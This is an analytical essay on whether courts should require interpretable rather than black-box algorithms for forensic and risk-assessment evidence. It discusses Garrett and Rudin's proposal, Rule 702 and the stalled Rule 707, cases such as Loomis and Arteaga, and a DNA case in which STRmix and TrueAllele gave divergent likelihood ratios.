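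A readable model might even weaken a defendant's discrimination claim. The Broward County rule lists wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants, but anyone can see that the lists don't mention race, so a judge looking for a discriminatory purpose would probably not find one. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that courts may not yet be receptive to these claims, and they cite the risk of discrimination as a reason for legislatures to act.

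### Reliability under Rule 702

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that her methods are reliable and that she applied them reliably to the case. Many judges had been admitting doubtful experts and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give them. A December 2023 amendment wrote into the rule that the side calling the expert must show that her evidence more likely than not meets the requirements. The drafters called the changes "especially pertinent" to forensic evidence in criminal cases.

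Garrett and Rudin think a prosecutor can't readily meet this standard with a black box. That is too strong as a claim about the method in general, since researchers can count a black box's mistakes without understanding how it works. They are more persuasive on the requirement that the method be applied reliably in the case at hand, because an average error rate can't show whether the program failed on a particular sample.

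The rule has a large gap for Garrett and Rudin's purposes, because the federal rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, one of the places where courts use risk scores.

### What judges have ordered

The rulings that Garrett and Rudin discuss go both ways.

| Case | Software | Result | Could people understand it after disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foley* (Pennsylvania, 2012) | DNA mixtures | No independent review | Specialists could |
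| *Collins* (New York trial court, 2015) | New York City's DNA program | Judge excluded the evidence | Specialists could |
| *Johnson* (federal court in New York, 2016) | New York City's DNA program | Judge ordered disclosure of the code | Specialists could |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | COMPAS | No disclosure, but written warnings for judges | Probably |
| *Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) | DNA mixtures | Court ordered disclosure of the code | Specialists could |
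| *Wakefield* (New York's highest court, 2022) | DNA mixtures | Evidence admitted without access to the code | Specialists could |
| *Arteaga* (New Jersey, 2023) | Facial recognition | Court ordered disclosure of design, operation and database | Not fully, if it was a neural network |

In most of these cases, the obstacle was secrecy. A right to disclosure would have given the defendants most of what they needed, and a right to interpretability would probably have added much only in *Arteaga*.

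Disclosure can take a long time when defendants have to fight for it, as they did with New York City's program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In *Collins*, prosecutors wanted an expert to tell jurors that a DNA mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it came from Collins and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people. The judge called the program "truly a 'black box'" because defence experts could not run it to test a different theory of the case. He found that it was not reliable enough, but other New York judges admitted its results.

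The federal judge in *Johnson* ordered disclosure in June 2016, and experts then found flaws in the program, including the way it grouped people by race. In 2019, a state judge ruled in *People v. Thompson* that relying on such evidence had been an error and suggested reviewing any convictions that resulted from it. The judge cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50 percent for samples from four or more people. Under Garrett and Rudin's proposal, the city would have had to open the program or justify its secrecy before prosecutors used it against anyone.

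*Pickett* and *Wakefield* show how much depends on who carries the burden. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey judges thought a court could not decide whether the software was reliable until independent experts had examined its code. They ordered the state to provide the code and the development records, with a protective order to guard the vendor's secrets. In *Wakefield*, the New York judges acknowledged that the developer's part in many of the validation studies was a legitimate concern. They nevertheless accepted the software as reliable and expected the defendant to show a "particularized" need for the code, although it is hard for a defendant to point to a particular flaw in a program he has never seen.

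Eric Loomis argued that Wisconsin had violated due process by using a secret COMPAS score in his sentencing. The state's supreme court rejected the claim because the program was proprietary and the judge was free to disregard the score. The court required written warnings, including one that the score relies on data about groups. Such a warning doesn't help a judge find a mistyped answer, and it wouldn't have exposed a mistake in Broward County, which reportedly spent years using the COMPAS score designed for parole to assess defendants before trial.

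Loomis's lawyers had asked for the source code but not for information about the training data or how the program worked, so the court never had to decide whether he was entitled to a score he could understand.

### Why face searches escape review

The FBI describes the result of a face search as an investigative lead rather than a positive identification. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a camera filmed someone stealing packages from a New York mailroom. The police department's face-recognition unit found one "possible match" among its mug shots, and a detective compared the two pictures and decided Reyes was the thief. The prosecution never offered the search as evidence. The judge treated it as one of several techniques that help police find suspects but don't produce results admissible at trial. No expert testified about the software, so the judge didn't have to consider whether it was reliable.

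A mistaken lead can still affect what the jury hears. Suppose the software returns the wrong man and police show an eyewitness his photograph among several others. As the *Arteaga* court noted, the witness then has "no actual perpetrator to choose". She may honestly pick the man the software found, and the jury will hear her identification as independent evidence. The court also recognized that the search's other candidates might point to someone else's guilt. It therefore required disclosure even if the prosecutor planned to call only the eyewitness.

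*Arteaga* helps only defendants who know that police ran a search, and some never find out. Many defendants also plead guilty and give up their trial rights. These are strong reasons for Garrett and Rudin to want legislation as well as court rulings.

### From the article to policy

In 2024, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, asked for comments on AI under an executive order from President Biden. In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) responded that AI in criminal justice must be "transparent, tested, and interpretable". Rudin was one of the seven signatories. The comment covers only predictive AI, not large language models.

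The comment discusses testing at much greater length than the Cornell article's recommendations do. It recommends giving independent researchers the model's formula, its code and the data used to train and test it, so they can check whether the developer's results are reproducible and whether the system performs as well on new data. Some systems change as they take in more data, so a model may behave differently after it has passed its tests. Garrett and colleagues also wanted all agencies to follow the White House's procurement guidelines, which required independent testing under realistic conditions but, as they noted, did not require interpretability. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidelines in January 2025.

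The comment is a little more cautious about accuracy than the article, which had called black boxes predictably worse. The seven signatories write that requiring openness would not reduce performance, though they add that black boxes tend to lead to worse decisions in practice. They go too far in claiming that a black box can't be statistically validated at all, because PCAST's approach to fingerprint examiners was to validate them without knowing how they reached their answers.

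Legislatures had mostly addressed disclosure when Garrett and Rudin surveyed the law in their 2024 article. They found that ten states had restricted some uses of facial recognition but none required it to be interpretable. Washington's law was the most detailed. It requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used the technology and to publish reports on the data it relies on. In Congress, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have stopped vendors from using trade secrecy to keep algorithms from defendants and put NIST in charge of vetting the algorithms. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, but it had not become law when the article appeared.

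Garrett and Rudin cite as a warning the First Step Act of 2018, which ordered a new risk assessment for federal prisoners. The act required a design review by a panel of researchers and annual validation of the tool, but it didn't require the tool to be a glass box. The developers later disclosed that they had found design errors. Garrett and Rudin think a glass box could have prevented such problems. The annual validation may have helped find the errors.

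Garrett and Rudin see the European Union's AI Act as a better model. Under the draft they quote, police uses of AI are high-risk, and users should be "able to interpret" the output. They want regulators to take this to mean that users can see which factors the system relied on in a particular case.

### The stalled federal rule

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, so it already covers DNA software. It doesn't clearly apply when a witness without expertise presents the output, such as an officer who ran a face search by pressing a button. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

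The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few saw no problem yet, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

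In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In a draft note, the committee advises judges that if nobody can explain an AI system's results, they should usually find that the party offering them has not shown that the method is reliable. That party could still succeed by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and present studies showing a low error rate.

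The draft rule is close to Garrett and Rudin's presumption, but the government could satisfy it much more easily. A prosecutor would need to show only that the black box was more likely than not reliable. Garrett and Rudin would also require the prosecutor to explain why an interpretable model could not do the job. The draft rule would also apply to defendants and parties to civil cases, whereas Garrett and Rudin would put the burden only on the government.

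The evidence committee did not send the new draft out for comment. In June, the committee that oversees it returned the proposal for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether a rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

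## Is it enough to show that a black box works?

Some forensic scientists disagree with Garrett and Rudin that courts need interpretable programs. They think a court needs evidence that a program is accurate under the conditions of the case, and that it can get this evidence without understanding how the program works.

Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) defend this view in *The opacity myth*, a response to *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*. The interviewers in that study had told judges, lawyers, laboratory managers and scholars that machine-learning methods are often black boxes "even to their developers". Morrison and colleagues, who develop such methods for comparing voices and cartridge cases, call this premise false. They say they can describe their algorithms exactly, share the software and data, and test a system under the conditions of each case. They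 instead consider an examiner's subjective judgment opaque, and laboratories seldom test it this way.

They argue that jurors need to understand only whether researchers validated the program under conditions close enough to those of the case, and whether it performed well enough. They note that Rule 702 and the *Daubert* rulings make validation a consideration for admitting evidence, but not whether jurors can understand the method. They also quote the statistician James Curran, who says an expert must use the best methods available, "not the ones that are the easiest to explain".

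Part of this dispute is about what it means to understand a network. A developer can know exactly how a network computes its scores and still be unable to say why it gave two particular faces a high score. Garrett and Rudin want to be able to explain particular scores. In *From understanding to justifying*, the philosopher Juan Durán and three colleagues from the Netherlands Forensic Institute concede that researchers can't do this, and can't predict how a slight change in the input would alter a network's output. They still think courts can rely on these networks to compare faces and voices.

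### Computational reliabilism

Durán and his colleagues base this on a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a program's output if she has good grounds for thinking that the program is reliable. Most people rely on weather forecasts in this way, without knowing any meteorology. In a forensic case, the output to be believed is the likelihood ratio, and the theory sorts the grounds for believing it into three types:

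- Technical grounds include measured accuracy, tests on data that resemble the case, and good software practice such as code review.
- Scientific grounds are reasons to think the task is possible at all. Faces and voices do carry information about identity.
- Social grounds include peer review, debate among experts, shared standards and the certification of practitioners.

Durán and colleagues expect expert witnesses to rely mostly on the technical grounds, and judges and jurors to rely more on the social ones, which are easier for outsiders to check.

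They illustrate the theory with a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces and reported about 90 percent accuracy. The criminals' photographs came from the police and the others from the web, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart. There is also no accepted theory that faces reveal criminality. Listing the facial features the network used could explain its answers, but it wouldn't make them credible.

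The example shows that neither an accuracy figure nor an explanation is enough. But reading a model can sometimes reveal a fault that testing misses. Durán and colleagues mention a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If snow appears with the same animal in the test photographs as in the training photographs, the program will do well. A person who could see that it was using the snow would know not to trust it.

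A similar problem can affect the likelihood ratio in a face comparison. Suppose a program gives a security-camera image and a suspect's photograph a similarity score of 0.8. An analyst collects other pairs of pictures taken in similar conditions and finds scores around 0.8 in 30 percent of same-person pairs and 0.1 percent of different-person pairs. The likelihood ratio is

0.30 / 0.001 = 300.

Now suppose she overlooked the poor lighting in the camera image, and that in such light 1 percent of different-person pairs score around 0.8. If the figure for same-person pairs stays the same, the correct ratio is only 30. Her validation tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because she chose the test pictures in the same way. Durán and colleagues recognise that this choice of data remains a subjective judgment. An analyst who knew which features the network used would know better which conditions to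 match, so interpretability could make the validation more trustworthy.

The theory has other gaps. A vendor may withhold the facts an expert needs, and there is no agreed way to weigh one ground against another. Durán and colleagues also say that their argument would fail if the European right to a fair trial turned out to require explainable methods. Garrett and Rudin make a similar argument from American constitutional rights, and a low error rate wouldn't answer it.

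### Should human examiners meet the same standard?

PCAST's reasoning gives Morrison and colleagues considerable support, since the council accepted fingerprint comparison because of black-box studies. If a neural network made fewer false identifications than a human examiner on equally difficult pairs, a judge applying PCAST's standard would have no reason to prefer the examiner. Albright and colleagues, who observed that human examiners would largely fail Garrett and Rudin's test, insist on empirical validation mainly because pattern comparison is subjective.

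An examiner can at least show the jury which ridge endings she relied on, and a defence lawyer can ask her why she ignored a difference. But her account may not describe how she reached her decision. Examiners often change their markings on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's, so the features she shows the jury may partly result from the comparison they are supposed to justify. In this respect she resembles a black box with an explanation added afterward, and Garrett and Rudin consider such explanations misleading when the black box is a machine.

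In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare a black box to a trial judge. An appeals court reviews the reasons a judge gives and doesn't ask what actually led her to the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and ethically justifiable even if nobody can explain it, much as patients trust paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison with judges is imperfect, because an appeals court can check a judge's written reasons against the trial record, while a face-recognition network may give the court only a score.

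Holding examiners to Garrett and Rudin's standard would exclude most fingerprint and firearms testimony. Demanding more of software is still reasonable when a readable program would do the job equally well, because a police department can buy that program, but nobody can make an examiner's brain readable.

The demand is harder to defend when the only alternative to the black box is a person, which may still be the case for face recognition. According to Durán and colleagues, deep-learning models have outperformed people at recognising faces in many tests. If a court excluded the model's result but let an examiner compare the same two pictures by eye, the jury might hear less accurate evidence that was no easier to inspect.

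### What an average leaves out

An average can mislead in a single case. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Abebe, Hardt and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right about 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong about the rest. If all the failures are mixtures of five people's DNA, which made up 1 percent of the test samples, then a jury that hears "99 percent accurate" in a five-person case is badly misled, although the figure is correct.

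An error rate also doesn't show whether an analyst entered the wrong number of contributors, or whether the sample contains less DNA than any the researchers tested. Interpretability makes a wrong input easier to catch, but it helps less when a case falls outside the tested range, as it would if a court in Ohio used the Broward County rearrest rule.

### One sample, two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in which analysts used two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, to interpret the same faint DNA sample from a plastic bag of drugs. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

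If the other evidence put the odds at 10 to 1 in favor of his DNA being on the bag, STRmix's ratio would reduce the probability to about 29 percent, and TrueAllele's lowest figure would reduce it to about 1 in 120,000.

In this case the prosecution, which Thompson advised, asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence, a request that usually comes from the defense. The judge held a hearing but never ruled. According to Perlin, Butt and Wilson's (2024) commentary on Thompson's article, the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA results, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

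Thompson compared the two programs' results at each place in the genome. He traced the gap to differences in their modelling methods and parameters, their estimates of each person's share of the DNA, and their thresholds. A threshold is the height below which a laboratory ignores a peak, because very low peaks may be noise. He also found that TrueAllele used an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some places.

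People connected with both programs attribute the gap mainly to the threshold. The laboratory that ran STRmix discarded every peak below 40 units, which left 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210. Perlin, whose company makes TrueAllele, and his two co-authors reran STRmix at other thresholds. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), writing from the STRmix side, did the same in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*.

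| Who ran STRmix | Threshold | Assumed contributors | How many times more probable the evidence was if the defendant did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 20 |
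| Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gave more information, but their own figures don't entirely fit this. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks but made the ratio about six times weaker. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed number of contributors. At a threshold of 25, assuming three contributors instead of two reduced it from 125,000 to 20. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person in the data and consider the two-person assumption far more probable.

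Thompson recommends that analysts repeat such tests with different thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues disagree because a lower threshold lets in both real peaks and noise, and the new ratio doesn't show which of them changed it. They also worry that analysts would pick the ratio they liked. That worry is reasonable, but a laboratory could deal with it by choosing the thresholds in advance and reporting every result.

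### What would have exposed the gap?

In this case, it took a second program to reveal that another established method would produce a figure at least 50,000 times as large as STRmix's 24. Such a gap seems unusual. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally agree on mixtures to within a factor of ten.

Disclosing the source code would not have been enough, because the laboratory had set the threshold when it validated its instrument and the analyst had judged how many people contributed. An outside expert needed those settings, the raw data and a working copy of each program. Fuller disclosure might have prevented some confusion. Perlin and colleagues say that Thompson speculated at length about why TrueAllele gave two possible genotypes a probability of zero, when it had actually given each about 0.0002.

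Interpretability helped specialists explain the gap once someone had noticed it, because they could examine the ratio for each place in the genome separately. When Kalafut and colleagues ran STRmix at a threshold of 25, the ratios at two places counted against the defendant's having contributed DNA, by factors of about 45 and 32, because both places had peaks from a second person that didn't match his DNA. A neural network that produced only an overall score wouldn't allow a comparable check. But examining the calculation doesn't settle which ratio is right.

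Thompson wants researchers to settle such questions by testing the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence. Kalafut and colleagues also want tests of whether a program's ratios are the right size. It also matters who runs the tests. Abebe and colleagues looked at eight published validation studies of TrueAllele and found that Perlin had co-written seven, while the eighth included thanks to him and two of his employees for their guidance.

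Even independent tests may be too small to confirm a very large ratio. If TrueAllele's ratios are the right size, then at most once in 1.2 million tests should someone who contributed DNA get a ratio of 1.2 million or more against his being a contributor. To check that by counting, researchers would need to test millions of real contributors. The STRmix validation by 31 laboratories covered 2,825 mixtures. A study of that size can show that a program rarely excludes real contributors, but it can't directly confirm a ratio in the millions. Confidence in such a number has to come partly from the model's assumptions, so someone independent needs to be able to inspect them. Otherwise, the laboratory should report no figure larger than its tests can support. Morrison and colleagues' two questions for jurors don't address this problem.

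### Letting the defence choose the tests

Abebe and colleagues propose bringing validation closer to the individual case by letting the defence choose the tests. The defence would first gather the available samples of known origin. It would then select several groups that resemble the defendant's sample, choose a measure of performance, such as the rate of false inclusions, and set a passing score. The program must pass in every group:

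check(*A*, *Q*) = pass for every *Q* in *F*,

where *A* is the program, *Q* is one group of samples and *F* is the full set of groups.

For a two-person mixture, one group might contain samples with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, another samples processed on the same make of equipment, and a third samples in which one person contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other. Good results in one group can't make up for failure in another. The defence needs a working copy of the program but doesn't have to understand it, so this testing also works on a black box. It answers much of the objection about averages, though it wouldn't reveal an error in entering the defendant's data.

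The main obstacle is the amount of data. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a program's error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 correct answers in a row, because a program with a 1 percent error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). Abebe and colleagues point to a public collection of several hundred mixtures from two, three or four people, which would soon run out if each group needed 299 close matches. Under their proposal, a program fails if a group is too small to test it properly, so a defence lawyer could defeat almost any program by defining the groups narrowly enough. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and expect the choices to be kept reasonable by the legal requirement that evidence be relevant. Their article proposes a framework but doesn't report a trial of it in court.

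### What lawyers and jurors can use

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the American public defence community, 13 of them public defenders. They asked how the interviewees had challenged software such as facial recognition and DNA programs. They also showed some interviewees sketches of possible tests, including one in which the defence picks difficult inputs.

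Many of the problems arose before anyone could examine a model. Several participants believed that police hid their use of facial recognition, and one said the defence would hear only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect. DNA reports sometimes didn't say that the laboratory had used software, and lawyers didn't recognise the wording of a likelihood ratio. Some records did not exist. One defender said police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight results of a face search, although the system returned about 200. Another participant described nondisclosure agreements that, read strictly, barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. When judges granted proper access, prosecutors and companies sometimes withdrew the evidence.

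Participants also struggled to persuade judges and jurors to question software, and to find and pay for experts. A model that a lawyer could read without help would reduce the need for experts, but a DNA program that only specialists can follow would not. Jin and Salehi recruited through a defence lawyers' association and personal contacts, and they didn't interview judges, prosecutors or laboratory staff. The interviews therefore show which obstacles defenders describe, but not how common those obstacles are.

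Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, studied how jurors might respond to an algorithm that compares bullets. Participants recruited online read testimony from an attempted robbery trial in which a bullet comparison was the only evidence linking the defendant to the scene. The researchers randomly varied whether the examiner reported a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, whether an algorithm's result supported her conclusion, and whether the testimony included pictures. The algorithm combined many decision trees to produce a score from 0 to 1, which was 0.989 for the match.

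When the examiner concluded that the bullets matched, 62 percent of participants would have convicted, compared with 5 percent when the examiner concluded that they didn't. The researchers detected no effect of the algorithm on ratings of reliability or credibility. This doesn't show that algorithms have no effect, because 508 of the 569 participants in the analysis rated the examiner's reliability in the top two of seven categories, which left little room for ratings to rise.

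Participants who read about the algorithm said they understood it less well than the examiner's own comparison. Of these participants, 61 percent rated their understanding of the algorithm 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 81 percent for the examiner's method. They were rating an account of how she compared the bullets, and may have felt they understood her judgment even though she couldn't fully describe its basis. The experiment didn't include a simpler algorithm, so it can't show whether jurors would make better use of a glass box.

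Rogers and Vanderplas also cite an earlier experiment by Garrett and two colleagues on fingerprint software. Mock jurors' estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the print didn't differ significantly between a likelihood ratio of 10 and one of 100,000. If jurors treat DNA ratios the same way, they might have responded to STRmix's ratio of 24 much as they would have to TrueAllele's 1.2 million.
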